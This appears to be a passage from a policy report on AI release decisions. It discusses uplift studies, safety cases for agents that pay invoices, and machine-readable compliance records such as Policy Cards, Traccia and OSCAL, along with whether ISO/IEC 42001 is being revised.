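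An automated benchmark can check whether the hospital summary tool reproduces an allergy from a patient's record, but not whether a busy doctor notices when the allergy is missing. Agents are also harder to test than systems that only answer questions, because they take many steps and may act differently on each attempt. If Alder's agent pays an invoice correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, a single run will probably miss the fault. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents as directly relevant to the draft.

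Other guidance also leaves a gap between measuring a system and deciding whether to release it. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. A release decision depends heavily on interpretation, since somebody has to judge whether a score of 97% is good enough for the product and its customers. The document also leaves out agent evaluations and red-team testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

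NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) covers uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare the results. This can show whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous. It could also show whether doctors with the summary tool make fewer mistakes than doctors who read the records themselves, a kind of baseline that many evaluations lack.

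Such studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. If 10% of unaided novices succeed at a task and a model raises that to 20%, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that updates its model every month would struggle to repeat the study each time, so it would have to argue that results for an earlier version still apply. A release record should include that argument.

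### Safety cases

Google DeepMind's policy calls for safety cases at certain capability levels. Engineers have long written these structured arguments for railways and nuclear plants. Each case covers a stated use and needs evidence for every step of its argument. The other documents mostly help a developer produce evidence, while in a safety case the developer explains why that evidence supports a release.

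Birch's case might begin by claiming that its agent is safe enough to pay ordinary supplier invoices of up to $5,000. That claim would rest on three narrower ones: the agent rarely pays the wrong account, the bank can recover most wrong payments, and staff will notice if the error rate rises. Birch's 3,000 trials support only the first. Birch would need records from the bank to support the second, and it might test the third by planting some wrong payments and counting how many its staff catch. The case should also state what would make it invalid, such as a new model or a customer whose invoices are in another language.

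Writing the argument down exposes missing evidence that a list of documents can hide. Alder could tick a box for "monitoring plan", but would find it harder to explain why the plan would catch a wrong payment in time. However, the developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, so a reviewer has to look for evidence against each claim as well as check the developer's evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a good example of what a reviewer can add. It broadly accepted the report's conclusion but gave less credit to some of the reasons.

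A safety case would also need someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't replace a threshold. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 covers how to structure such arguments for systems and software in general, but SC 42's business plan doesn't list safety cases among its new areas of AI work.

### Records that software can check

A developer with 50 releases a year would produce 50 of these records, more than an auditor is likely to read. If the records were machine-readable, a program could at least check that every release has one. In the insurer's audit, that check would have found the two untested updates immediately.

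Mavračić's Policy Cards put an AI agent's rules into a file with ten required sections on matters such as permitted actions, monitoring and performance limits. Before deployment, a program checks the file for missing sections, impossible dates and similar faults. The developer then stores the file's version number, its limits, any approved exceptions and a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. A compliance officer can then approve the file, and any later change creates a new version that needs new approval. The developer can also set its release software to reject a deployment whose file fails the check.

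Mavračić tried the format on three main scenarios: a bank's payment agent, a system that sorts patients by urgency, and a military planning assistant. The files for these passed the checks, which shows that the format can express quite different rules, but not how often a real agent would obey them.

The bank example also shows what such a check can miss. Its published rules allow low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known payees, and send payments of 1,000 or more to new payees to a human. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee fits neither rule. A low-risk payment to a known payee from an unexpected location fits both a rule that allows it and one that requires a human. The published rules are only a selection, and the full file may cover both cases. But the checks that Mavračić describes don't test for gaps or contradictions, so a person would still have to look for them.

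*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) builds the record from what a system does while it runs. The paper's example is an assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan. The developer first registers the assistant as high-risk. When a request arrives, the Traccia software checks it for attempts to manipulate the model and removes personal details such as email addresses. It then logs the model's name, the response time and hashes of the input and output. A human reviewer's name and decision go into the same record. The software exports everything as one file with its own hash.

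The hash can show that someone later changed the file, but only if an outsider holds a copy of the original hash. Otherwise, whoever alters the file can calculate a new hash. A matching hash also doesn't mean that the record was complete or the loan decision right. Because Traccia records a system in operation, it produces release evidence only if the developer runs Traccia during tests, before customers use the system.

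Naik and colleagues work for Algen.AI, the company behind Traccia. They give the loan example and compare Traccia's features with those of eight other products, but they didn't measure how many problems it catches or misses. The software currently links its records to articles of the AI Act, and support for ISO/IEC 42001 is planned.

Another proposal may suit release decisions better. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) applies OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls, to the AI Act. OSCAL has one kind of file for the assessment plan, which includes the pass criteria, and another for the results, which includes values and times. If Alder had to submit its plan before the test, software could show that Alder later changed the limit. The US government already requires OSCAL in FedRAMP, its programme for authorising cloud services, so some large developers will know the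 format.

### Is a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 under way?

No revision of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to be under way. In its 2025 business plan, the subcommittee said only that the responsible working group would assess a "possible revision" of its existing documents within three years. The European edition of March 2026 also left the 2023 text unchanged.

The subcommittee is instead writing ISO/IEC 42003, guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC began the project on 11 March 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a newly registered project. The guidance could recommend a standard release record, with examples for small and large companies, but it couldn't require one.

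A fairly small revision could make the record compulsory. Clause 6.1.3 already requires management to accept the residual risks. If it required that acceptance for each release, with the version and the test results attached, a developer couldn't avoid the duty by excluding a control. The committee would still have to define "release", or developers could call an early launch a pilot.

Certification schemes for particular sectors might require release evidence sooner. ISO's members are now reviewing a draft of ISO/IEC 42007, published in August (ISO/IEC, 2026), which gives guidance on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves. A scheme for insurers, of the kind the Standards Council of Canada recommends for higher-risk uses, could require a record for every release. Someone would have to write it, and insurers would need a reason to join.

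NIST is taking comments on the draft of version 2.0 of its framework. Anyone who wants Manage 1.1 to call for a version number, a sample size and a signature can propose it now.
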